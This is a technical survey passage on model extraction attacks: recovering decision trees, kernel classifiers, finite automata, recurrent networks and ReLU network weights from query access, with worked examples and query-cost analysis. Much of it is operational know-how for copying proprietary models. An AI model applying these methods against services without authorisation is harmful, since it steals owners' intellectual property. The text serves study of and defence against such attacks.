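The attack needs fewer queries if the service accepts incomplete inputs. BigML, a service that let owners charge for access to their trees, allowed customers to leave features blank. The tree then stopped at the first question about a blank feature and returned a prediction for that point. The attacker starts with a completely blank input, which stops at the first question, and fills in one feature at a time. The feature that changes the stopping point is the one used in that question. After finding how the question divides the inputs, the attacker repeats the process one level down. For a 318-leaf tree built from tax data, incomplete inputs reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. In a live test on BigML, the team recovered a 26-leaf credit tree exactly with 1,150 queries, compared with 1,722 using complete inputs.

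Path-finding needs more queries than other attacks that use confidence values. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports 66 to 317 queries per parameter, or 44 to 91 with incomplete inputs. Path-finding can also miss parts of a tree if leaves share identifiers. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. With complete inputs, the copy agreed with it on only 86.4% of random inputs, although the version with incomplete inputs still recovered it perfectly. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that owners can easily prevent that version by refusing incomplete inputs.

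### Recovering a tree from labels alone

If the owner returns only labels, path-finding cannot distinguish two leaves with the same label. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this case, but they expected that training a new tree on the answers would work badly because tree-growing programs are greedy. These programs pick whichever first question looks best and never change it, so changing a few examples can change the whole tree.

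Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried it with importance-weighted active learning, a general method that decides which labels are worth a query:

1. Generate a random input x, and take the tree that best fits the labels collected so far.
2. Find the best rival tree that gives x a different label. The team approximated it by changing the current tree's label for x.
3. Compare how well the two trees fit the collected labels. If they are nearly equal, those labels do not settle the answer for x, so query it. If the rival is much worse, query x only with some small probability p.
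4. Give each queried label a weight of 1/p in later comparisons. A label queried with probability 0.1 counts ten times, to make up for similar inputs that the attacker skipped.

The original method takes its inputs from a pool of real data, but the team generated them uniformly at random, so the attacker needs no data. The team compared the results with path-finding:

| Dataset | Path-finding: queries | Labels only: queries | Hidden tree: accuracy | Label-only copy: accuracy |
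|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| GSS happiness | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

On the two larger problems, withholding identifiers increased the number of queries the attack needed by a factor of about 13. At Microsoft's 2019 price of $0.0005 per query, the Adult tree would have cost $122 instead of $9, which is unlikely to deter a determined competitor.

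However, the result is also weaker. The accuracies measure agreement with the true labels, not with the hidden tree. On the steak data, the copy is right 21 percentage points more often than the original, so the two must disagree on at least 21% of the test inputs. On Adult, the accuracies are consistent with any disagreement between 1% and 38.6%. The experiment shows that an attacker who sees only labels can obtain a tree of similar quality, but not that the attacker can obtain the owner's tree.

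### Kernel classifiers

Retraining on well-chosen labels also works on kernel support vector machines. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to keep its boundary far from the examples of both classes. The kernel version can have a curved boundary. It gives an input x the score

α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_sK(x, x_s) + b,

where x₁, …, x_s are stored training examples and K measures similarity. The sign of the score is the label.

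For some kernels, such as polynomials, a kernel classifier is the same as a halfspace over a longer list of features that includes products of the original ones. Tramèr and colleagues suggested running Lowd and Meek's attack on the longer list, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that some queries on that list correspond to no actual input. If the list contains x and x², for example, no input gives x = 1 and x² = 5.

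For the radial-basis kernel, where similarity fades with distance, the list would be infinitely long. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used adaptive retraining. The attacker queries random inputs, trains a local copy on the answers, queries more inputs near the copy's decision boundary, and trains again. At the largest query budgets, which averaged 2,050 queries, the copies matched the hidden classifiers on over 99% of tested inputs.

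Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead chose the inputs by active selection. In each round, the attacker generates a batch of random inputs, scores them all with the local copy, and queries only the one whose score is closest to zero. Scoring the batch uses no queries because it doesn't involve the owner. The attacker retrains the copy after every answer, so all earlier answers inform the choice of each new query.

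| Dataset | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | Active selection: queries | Accuracy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11 times |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9 times |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% | 227 times |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5 times |

The team reports using 5 to 224 times fewer labels, although the Adult figures work out at 227. On the other three datasets the reduction is at most 11 times, and the copies make roughly 3.5 to 5 times as many errors as those from adaptive retraining, so some of the reduction may come from stopping earlier. The Adult result is better on both measures, but it is odd that 48 labels were enough, since that is fewer than half the number of features in the dataset. This classifier must have been unusually easy to imitate on the test inputs.

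### Using the owner's explanations

Some services explain their decisions with a counterfactual, a similar input that would have received a different answer. A rejected applicant might learn that the lender would have approved the loan at an income of $42,000. This helps the applicant, and laws such as the EU's AI Act push companies towards more transparency. But a counterfactual also reveals a point on the model's decision boundary, which an attacker who sees only labels would have to find by bisection.

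A single counterfactual can be enough to recover a halfspace. The shortest step across a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the step from the input to the counterfactual has the same direction as the weight vector. The counterfactual then gives the threshold. This assumes that the owner measures straight-line distance. If the owner instead adds up the changes to each feature, the nearest counterfactual usually changes only the feature with the largest weight and reveals much less. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* analyses how the choice of distance affects the number of queries.

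Early attacks on other models simply added counterfactuals to the training data for a copy. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. One of these attacks, on logistic regressions and neural networks, reached about 93% agreement on the Adult data with 1,000 queries. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, went further and recovered trees exactly. Their attack needs no leaf identifiers, but the owner must return the nearest counterfactual within any box that the attacker specifies:

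1. Start with a box that contains all possible inputs.
2. Query the centre of the box and ask for the nearest counterfactual inside it.
3. If there is one, cut the box in two at the value where the counterfactual differs from the centre, and repeat with both parts.
4. If there is none, the whole box has the same label and is finished.

Suppose a lender scales income and repayment score to between 0 and 1. Anyone with a score above 0.6 gets a loan. Of the others, those with an income above 0.55 go to a human reviewer, and the rest are rejected. The attacker starts with an income and score of 0.5, which gets a rejection. The nearest different outcome is at an income just above 0.55, so the attacker splits the space there. But each half still contains the cutoff at a score of 0.6, so the attacker has to find it twice. Each half takes three queries, one to find the cutoff and two to confirm the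 resulting boxes. With the first query, that makes seven. Someone who knew the tree and only wanted to verify it would split on score first and need five.

Khouna and colleagues use this comparison to measure efficiency. The competitive ratio of an attack is the largest possible ratio between its query count and that of an attacker who knows the model in advance. Here the ratio is 7/5. This measure separates the extra queries an attacker makes because it doesn't know the model from those required by the model's complexity, since even an attacker who knows the model needs many queries to verify a tree whose regions form a chessboard.

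In the worst case, the ratio grows quickly with the number of features. If feature i has sᵢ different cutoffs, and there are n in total, the attack may need 2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1 queries, compared with 2n + 1 for the all-knowing attacker. For 20 cutoffs, the all-knowing attacker needs 41 queries, while the attack may need 241 if the cutoffs are split evenly between two features and 118,097 if they are spread evenly over ten. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other attack that only keeps dividing boxes in this way can have a better ratio, wherever in the box it places its queries, though a different kind of attack might.

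The trees in their experiments were much easier to recover than the worst case. The attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, though the gap was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most features. Part of the gap may come from the team running path-finding to a precision of 0.00001, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had used 0.001. The finer setting adds six or seven bisection steps for each cutoff.

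The attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that forests would be harder to extract than single trees. Khouna and colleagues recovered forests of 100 trees, with 6,855 nodes on average, using about 130 queries. They tested forests only on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records with just five features, three of them yes/no. Each query either splits a box or finishes one, so 130 queries correspond to only about 65 finished boxes. The trees in such a forest largely repeat one another. It is unclear how many queries a forest with dozens of numerical features would take.

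Copies trained on counterfactuals agreed with the same forests on 98% to 100% of inputs. The team fixed the number of queries at 3,000, so the results don't show how few would have been enough. Unlike the box-cutting attack, which ends with proof that the copy is exact, these attacks give no sign of when the copy is exact.

That proof depends on the owner's honesty and on an exact method for finding counterfactuals. The team used an optimisation program that always finds the nearest one, but many services would use a faster, approximate method. If that method misses a counterfactual, the attacker will mark a box as finished when it still contains two labels. *Cutpurse* (2026), another study of extraction from explanations, does not assume that the attacker can obtain counterfactuals.

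A copied tree may give every input the same label as the original but apply different tests in a different order. Labels and counterfactuals cannot reveal this difference in structure. *BarkBeetle* (2025) criticises existing attacks for missing how often a tree uses the same feature along a path. It recovers such details by causing faults in the hardware that runs the tree, while *TrEEStealer* uses information that leaks from a processor's protected area. Both attacks require access that a customer who can only send queries does not have.

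## Recovering a regular language

Halfspaces and decision trees take a fixed number of features, but other models read a sequence of any length, such as the characters of a web address or the messages in a login. The simplest of these is the deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite number of states and starts in a particular one. Each symbol it reads moves it to a state that depends only on the symbol and the current state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it ends in one of them. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

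One regular language consists of the strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by three. An automaton for this language needs three states, one for each remainder. Each a moves it to the next remainder, and each b leaves it in the same state. Remainder 0 is the starting state and the only accepting one, so the automaton accepts aabab and rejects abba. By contrast, no finite automaton can check whether parentheses balance when they can be nested to any depth, because it would have to count without limit.

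Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed sample of labelled strings is NP-complete. In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm that avoids this problem by choosing the strings itself. L* needs a teacher who answers membership and equivalence queries and gives a counterexample whenever a proposed automaton is wrong. A prediction service answers only membership queries, which is a serious limitation, but the algorithm is easier to follow with both kinds of query.

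### How L* finds the states

The learner cannot see the hidden states, but it can tell some of them apart. If two strings lead to the same state, adding the same suffix to both always gives strings with the same label. In the example above, a and aa are both rejected. Adding another a to each gives aa, which is rejected, and aaa, which is accepted, so a and aa lead to different states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton for a regular language has exactly one state for each group of strings that no suffix can separate.

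L* records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the cell holds the label of the prefix followed by the suffix. The prefixes in the upper part of the table stand for the states found so far. The lower part has every upper prefix extended by one symbol, which shows where each state's moves lead. At first, the only upper prefix and the only suffix are the empty string, written ε.

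The table has to pass two checks before the learner can build an automaton from it:

- **Closedness.** Every row in the lower part must also occur in the upper part. If one doesn't, some move leads to a state that has no representative yet, so the learner moves that prefix to the upper part and adds its extensions below.
- **Consistency.** If two upper prefixes have the same row, their extensions by any symbol must also have the same row. If they don't, the two prefixes lead to different states. The learner separates them with a new column, whose suffix is that symbol followed by the suffix on which the extensions differ.

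Each distinct row in the upper part then becomes a state of the hypothesis automaton. The row of ε is the starting state, and a state is accepting if its cell in the ε column contains yes. From the row of a prefix s, the symbol c leads to the row of s followed by c. The learner submits this automaton as an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the upper part, fills in the missing cells and repeats the checks.

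The run for the example is short:

1. The learner queries ε, a and b, and gets yes, no and yes. No upper row contains a no, so the learner moves a up and queries aa and ab, which both get a no. The table is now closed.
2. The hypothesis has two states. The first a moves it to a rejecting state that it never leaves, so it accepts only strings without any a's. The teacher returns the counterexample aaa.
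3. The learner adds aa and aaa to the upper part and queries the new strings. The prefixes a and aa both have a no, but their extensions aa and aaa have different labels. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds a column for the suffix a.
4. The completed table passes both checks:

| Prefix | Part | Followed by ε | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | yes | no |
| a | upper | no | no |
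| aa | upper | no | yes |
| aaa | upper | yes | no |
| b | lower | yes | no |
| ab | lower | no | no |
| aab | lower | no | yes |
| aaaa | lower | no | no |
| aaab | lower | yes | no |

The upper part has three different rows, one for each remainder. Reading an a moves from the row of aa to the row of aaa, which is the same as the row of ε, and reading a b never changes the row. The teacher confirms the automaton. The learner has used 14 different strings and two equivalence queries.

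Angluin proved that the hypothesis always agrees with every cell of the table, and that any different language that also agrees needs an automaton with more states. The hidden automaton agrees with the table too, so a wrong hypothesis has fewer states than it does. Each counterexample leads to a new hypothesis with at least one more state, so the process has to end. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gave the first computer-checked proof that L* is correct. The proof applies directly to a program that runs the algorithm, so it would fail if a bug violated one of the proved properties.

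### How many queries L* needs

Suppose the smallest automaton has n states, the alphabet has k symbols and no counterexample is longer than m. L* makes at most n equivalence queries, because the first hypothesis has at least one state and each counterexample adds at least one more. The number of membership queries is at most the number of cells. The upper part has at most n + m(n − 1) prefixes, since each of up to n − 1 counterexamples can add m of them. With the extensions there are k + 1 times as many rows, and there are at most n columns. The bound is therefore

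n(k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)).

For 100 states, ten symbols and counterexamples of 1,000 symbols, this comes to 109 million. Nearly all of that comes from the prefixes of the counterexamples, and most of these prefixes add nothing new.

In *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1989; longer version 1993), Rivest and Schapire extract one useful suffix from each counterexample. The learner runs the hypothesis on the first i symbols of a counterexample of length m, replaces those symbols with the stored prefix for the state reached, and queries the resulting string. When i = 0, this string is the counterexample itself. When i = m, it is just a stored prefix, whose label is the one the hypothesis wrongly gave the counterexample. The answer must change between these two points, and a binary search finds a change with about log₂ m queries. The symbols after the change form a suffix that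 separates two strings the hypothesis had assigned to the same state.

In the example, the answer for the counterexample aaa is yes. After reading one a, the hypothesis is in the state with the stored prefix a. Appending the remaining aa to that prefix gives aaa, so the answer is still yes. After reading two a's, the hypothesis is in the same state, but appending the remaining a gives aa, and the answer is no. Because the answer changes here, the useful suffix is the final a. Adding it as a column separates aa from a, and the learner finishes after querying 11 different strings instead of 14.

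The upper part now needs only one prefix per state, so about (k + 1)n² + n log₂ m queries are enough. This reduces the bound for the larger case above from 109 million to about 111,000. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) presents this later version instead of Angluin's original.

Rivest and Schapire also dealt with machines that the learner cannot restart. L* assumes that every string begins in the starting state, but a service's responses may depend on what a customer sent earlier. Their learner uses a homing sequence, a fixed series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine ends up in.

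### The missing equivalence queries

A customer of a prediction service cannot submit an automaton and ask for an input that the automaton gets wrong. Membership queries alone cannot prove that a copy is correct, because infinitely many regular languages are consistent with any finite set of answers.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig prove that if every counterexample is genuine, L* stops and never produces an automaton larger than the smallest correct one. Only the correctness of the final automaton depends on the teacher never confirming a wrong one. An attacker can check each supposed counterexample with one membership query, so the remaining danger is stopping too early, with a copy that has too few states.

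A password is a hard case for membership queries. Suppose a lock accepts one six-digit code and rejects every other string of digits. Its automaton has eight states: one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six, and a dead state for strings that can no longer become the code. L* starts by querying the empty string and the ten single digits. The lock rejects them all, so the first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything. An equivalence query would then reveal the code, because it is the only counterexample.

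With membership queries alone, the attacker can only guess. Angluin proved the lower bound by imagining an owner who has not yet chosen the code and answers no to every guess. Each answer rules out at most one of the million codes, so the attacker needs 999,999 queries to narrow them to one. If the owner picks the code at random, the attacker needs about half a million guesses on average.

At Amazon's 2019 price, all one million queries would cost $100. Each extra digit adds only one state to the automaton but makes the attack ten times as expensive. Recovering a ten-digit code, whose automaton has 12 states, would cost up to $1 million. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how many membership queries an attacker needs.

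The lock is hard to crack because each attempt reveals so little. If a red light came on at the first wrong digit, the attacker could find the digits one by one with at most ten tries each, or 60 in all, even though the underlying machine would be the same.

### Testing with random strings

Angluin's 1988 paper replaces each equivalence query with a batch of random tests. The attacker draws strings from some distribution, queries them and compares the answers with the hypothesis. A disagreement is a genuine counterexample. If there is none, the attacker accepts the hypothesis. For the i-th check, the number of strings needed is

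qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

A hypothesis that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of the strings passes q tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). With the formula's value for q, this is at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities sum to at most δ over any number of checks. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the final hypothesis disagrees with the hidden automaton on less than a fraction ε of the strings in that distribution.

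For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check takes 369 strings, and each later check takes about 69 more than the one before. An automaton with 100 states may require 100 checks, which add up to about 380,000 strings. Testing can therefore take more queries than the 111,000 needed for learning, although a failed check stops at its first counterexample and usually uses far fewer strings than a full check.

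The choice of distribution strongly affects whether the learned automaton is useful. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues, 2024) generates a string symbol by symbol and stops with a fixed probability μ after each one. If μ is 1/7, the average length is six, but a random string of digits matches the lock's code only once in about 18 million attempts. The attacker will almost certainly accept the automaton that rejects everything. The guarantee still holds, since this copy is right on nearly all random strings, but the copy is useless for opening the lock. If the attacker could sample what real users type, they would find the code almost at once.

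Ye and colleagues found that random strings must be long enough to reach a relevant part of the automaton. They tested a successor to L* by Kearns and Vazirani, which adds exactly one state per round, on several hundred random automata with errors in their answers. When a random process had flipped the labels of some strings, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the noisy system was. But when the errors followed a pattern produced by a counting machine, the learner tended to learn the errors too. Patternless errors are hard for a small automaton to reproduce, so limiting the number of rounds helps filter them out.

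### Exact tests with a limit on the states

An attacker who knows that the hidden automaton has at most n states can check a hypothesis exactly. The W-method, which engineers developed in the 1970s to test circuits and protocols, provides a finite list of strings for this. If the hypothesis has h states, each test string consists of three parts:

1. a stored prefix that leads to one of the h states,
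2. any string of up to n − h + 1 symbols,
3. a suffix from a set that tells all h states apart.

If the hidden automaton gives the expected label for every string on the list, the copy is exact, provided the middle part is long enough to reach any states the hypothesis has missed.

In the example with three remainders, the prefixes are ε, a and aa and the suffixes are ε and a. If the attacker knows there are at most three states, the middle part is at most one symbol long and the strings on the list are already in the observation table, so the attacker needs no further queries. If there may be a fourth state, the list has at most 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 strings. If there may be ten extra states, it has at most 24,570 strings.

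Each extra state makes the list longer by a factor of roughly the size of the alphabet. For the lock, the first hypothesis has one state and the limit is eight, so the attacker would have to try every string of up to eight digits. There are 111 million of these, far more than the million possible codes, because the test also covers every other automaton with up to eight states. An attacker who knows that the target is a six-digit lock can skip most of these strings.

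Knowing that the states are easy to reach can also help. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* gives a procedure that starts with one long random walk through the automaton. If the walk visits every state, the learner can recover the automaton exactly without equivalence queries. The cover time is roughly how long such a walk has to be. It is very small for the automaton that counts a's in threes, because the walk visits every state after two a's, which takes four random symbols on average. In the lock, the first wrong digit leads to the dead state, so a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the accepting state.

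*Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) shows that random walks are enough to learn typical automata. In a typical automaton, the transitions between states can be as hard for the learner as possible, but each state is accepting or rejecting at random. Walks from neighbouring states then usually soon produce different outputs. The lock is far from typical because seven of its eight states reject.

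### Protocols as hidden automata

Software testers were among the main users of L* long before anyone sold access to large neural networks. A program that implements a communication protocol replies according to where it is in a conversation. The tester treats each type of message as a symbol and a short exchange as a string. Because the program replies to every message, it is a Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output for each move. Researchers have extended L* to such machines.

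In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll applied this to implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. They learned a state machine for each program by sending it messages, then looked for paths that the standard does not allow. They found new security flaws in three implementations. Because each program had a different state machine, the learned machine could also identify which program a server was running. Mascherbauer and Aichernig list similar work on the remote login protocol SSH, the messaging protocol MQTT, and the version control system Git.

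Several things made these targets easier to learn than the lock. A tester can group the enormous number of possible messages into a few types, which keeps the alphabet small. The replies reveal much more than a single yes or no at the end would. Once a server closes the connection, the tester can skip every longer sequence that begins the same way. The published standard gives a rough idea of how many states to expect, although a bug may add others. Missing a rare state matters less, since the tester wants to find flaws and a partial model can already reveal some. Even so, Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* names scaling as one of the main difficulties in applying L* to system design and verification.

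### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and it updates its memory, a vector of numbers, after each one. If it outputs yes or no at the end, it can serve as the owner's hidden model, and we can use L* to look for a small automaton that describes it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L* to extract automata from two common kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. Membership queries only required running the network. For equivalence queries, they grouped the network's memory vectors into regions and treated each region as a state of a second automaton, which they explored alongside the one from L*. When the two automata disagreed on a string, they checked the network's output to see which was wrong. If it was the one from L*,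 they gave L* the string as a counterexample. If it was the second, they split a region and continued.

The method worked very well on small regular languages. It recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each of seven networks that had learned standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states. For 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages, it extracted exactly the language used in training. When the networks had 100 numbers per layer and the target automata had ten states, the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the networks on at least 99.9% of tested strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. Older methods that divided the network's memory into a fixed grid often produced automata with more than 60,000 states.

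However, a customer who can only send inputs cannot see the memory vectors. The team's comparison with random testing is therefore more relevant to an attacker. They trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters, and gave each method 400 seconds:

| Network | With memory vectors: agreement | Nesting depth learned | With random strings: agreement | Nesting depth learned |
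|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 8 | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 8 | 94.19% | 3 |

Agreement here means agreement with the network on its training strings. L* learned one more level of nesting from each useful counterexample. Random sampling rarely finds such counterexamples. With 28 symbols, the string (()) comes up about once in 615,000 random strings of length four. This is a milder form of the password problem. An attacker could do better by building nested strings deliberately, but would first have to guess what the network is for.

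L* did poorly on another network, which was not close to any small automaton. The network classified simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but the method soon found that the network also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, L* had built an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Random testing found no counterexamples beyond the one supplied at the start, so an attacker who relied on it would have seen no reason to continue.

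Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can represent what this network learned. Perfect test scores are therefore a poor guide to how easy a network is to copy. The goal of L* is to reproduce everything the network does, including behaviour that its owner never intended and does not know about. This helps testers because each counterexample that reveals such behaviour exposes a mistake in the network.

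### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, which look back over all earlier symbols instead of updating a single memory vector. Their symbols are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model may have 50,000 of them. L* has to extend every stored prefix by every symbol, so an automaton with only ten states over 50,000 tokens requires 500,000 rows, with up to ten queries for each row. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that avoids this growth and handles very large or even infinite alphabets, but it learns from recorded runs of a recurrent network instead of choosing its own queries.

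Some simplified transformers recognise only regular languages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Angluin and others that transformers in which each position attends to just one earlier position recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that can be described without an operation for unlimited repetition. Such transformers cannot check whether the number of a's in a string is a multiple of three. But the language containing only one six-digit code is star-free, so an attacker may need almost a million queries even for this restricted class.

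Real language models combine information from all earlier positions, and they output probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues approximate a transformer with one layer by a weighted automaton, which attaches a number to each move and adds up the results over all possible paths. They build it from a table like the one in L*, but filled with numerical outputs instead of labels. The table uses every string up to a chosen length as both a prefix and a suffix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has 2.5 billion prefixes and about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells, so the method as described cannot be run on a commercial model.

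The first step of their construction is also limited. It replaces the transformer's attention with a recurrent network, but building that network requires knowing in advance how the last token will weight the earlier ones. A single network for all inputs would have to keep a separate running total for every possible last token. The paper also observes that if a property must hold for every string up to some length, a method that uses only queries may have to try all of them. The lock is the simplest example.

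Others have tried to recover ordinary finite automata. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues treated transformers as black boxes. They approximated each model's behaviour with an automaton whose states vary continuously, then converted it into one with finitely many states. The result is an approximation without the guarantee that L* gives when a teacher answers both kinds of query.

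A transformer may not contain the automaton that an attacker hopes to find. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) cites experiments by Vafa and colleagues on transformers trained on sequences from very large automata representing board games and city maps. The transformers had not reconstructed those automata. Extracting a state machine from such a model would at best yield the model's flawed version of the automaton, which may not be small or regular.

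Automata have been more useful for describing what language models do as agents, carrying out a task in steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds a small state machine from records of such runs, based on which step directly followed which. Building the machine takes milliseconds and requires no tuning. It can be used to predict the next step, detect that a run is likely to fail and stop it early. It beat an existing method on all eight datasets when used as a memory of how to carry out tasks. But the machine describes the order of steps in a workflow, which is far simpler than the model that chooses them. It is also built only from past runs, so an attacker who wants to know how the agent would respond to an unusual input still has to send that input.

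## Recovering the weights of a neural network

An automaton only describes how a network behaves. Other attacks recover the network's weights by using the fact that many networks are linear over any small enough region of inputs. If the owner returns numbers instead of labels, an attacker can recover a linear function by solving equations.

Logistic regression is the easiest case, and the attack by Tramèr and colleagues with d + 1 queries can be worked by hand for two features. The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The attacker inverts this formula to get z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the three unknowns. Suppose a lender's model has a weight of 2 for income and −1 for debt, with b = −1. Three queries are enough:

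| Query (income, debt) | Probability returned | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ = 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1192 | −2 | w₂ = −2 + 1 = −1 |

Any three inputs will work as long as they don't all lie on one line. An attacker who sees only labels could find the boundary by bisection, but not how steeply the probability rises across it.

### One hidden layer

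A ReLU unit adds its weighted inputs to a constant called the bias. If the sum is positive, the unit is on. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The network is linear as long as no unit switches between on and off. When one unit switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, and the size of the change depends only on that unit's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, based their attack on this change. They compared the attack to breaking a cipher by encrypting chosen messages, and noted that nobody designs neural networks to resist such attacks.

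Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

The attacker knows the number of units, can query any input and receives the exact value of f.

1. The attacker moves along the line x₂ = 0 and measures the slope of f with pairs of nearby queries. The slope is −2 at x₁ = 3 and 1 at x₁ = 5, so a unit switches somewhere in between. Extending the two straight pieces until they meet puts the switch at x₁ = 4.
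2. On each side of the switch, the attacker measures the slope in both features. It is (−2, 2) on one side and (1, 8) on the other, a difference of (3, 6). The second unit contributes equally to both slopes, so it cancels out.
3. The first unit's weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2, and the attacker sets them to 1 and 2. The unit's sum is zero at (4, 0), so its bias is −4. The same steps at (−1, 0) give the second unit's weights and bias.
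4. The attacker still doesn't know on which side the first unit is on. A step of (1, 1) changes the first unit's sum and leaves the second's alone. From (4, 0), where f is −5, a step forward to (5, 1) gives 4, while a step back to (3, −1) still gives −5. The unit must be off at (3, −1). A similar test settles the second unit.
5. Only the factors 3 and −2 and the constant 5 are left. The output is linear in these three numbers, so the attacker solves for them as in logistic regression.

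Step 4 is necessary because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) are different functions, so the sign of a unit's weights matters even though their overall size does not. The step also requires enough inputs. If the network had three hidden units and two inputs, it would usually be impossible to change one unit's sum while leaving the other two unchanged.

### What no query can settle

The attacker could set the first weight to 1 because a unit's outgoing weight can make up for any change of scale. The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary. If a unit is off for every permitted input, its weights never affect the output. If a unit is always on, it just outputs its weighted sum, so many combinations of its weights and the next layer's weights give the same function.

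Labels leave more of the network undetermined than scores do. A classifier with several classes computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same linear function to every score, does not change any label.

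### Peeling off the layers

In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, computes its output for any input and then treats the remaining layers as a smaller network. But a search along a line finds switches from all layers mixed together. Carlini and colleagues picked out the first-layer switches by looking for weight ratios that recurred. A first-layer unit switches along a flat surface, so the attacker gets the same ratios wherever the search crosses it. The surface of a deeper unit bends wherever it meets that of an earlier unit, so its ratios vary from point to point.

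From the second layer on, the attacker can't change a layer's inputs one at a time. On average, half of the units in the previous layer are off, and the weights attached to them can't be observed. The attacker therefore takes small random steps, solves for the observable weights, and merges partial results from several switching points. If two partial results overlap and agree up to scale, they very likely belong to the same unit.

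Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third unrecoverable. The 2020 attack corrects for this by computing where a copied unit should switch, using further queries to find the true switching points nearby, and solving for the weights again.

The largest network recovered this way had 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 100,480 parameters, and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Recovering it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and no weight was off by more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. If a hidden layer was wider than the input, however, the attack had to try every combination of signs for that layer. The number of combinations doubles with each unit, from about a million for 20 units to 2²⁵⁶ for 256 units.

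*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this obstacle. In one of its methods, the attacker changes a unit's sum as much as possible in each direction and compares the effects on the output. The effect is usually larger on the side where the unit is on. The method worked on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each, but the experiment started from weights that were already correct except for their signs.

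*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis et al., 2025) reports that the best earlier attack recovered three layers of a network with eight layers of 16 units. After 36 hours it had found only six units of the fourth layer, even when given the first three layers exactly. The paper attributes this to two causes. Sometimes the collected points left the equations with more than one solution, and the attack returned a wrong one. The repetition test could also accept a unit from a later layer if the units in between happened to be on and off in the same pattern at both points.

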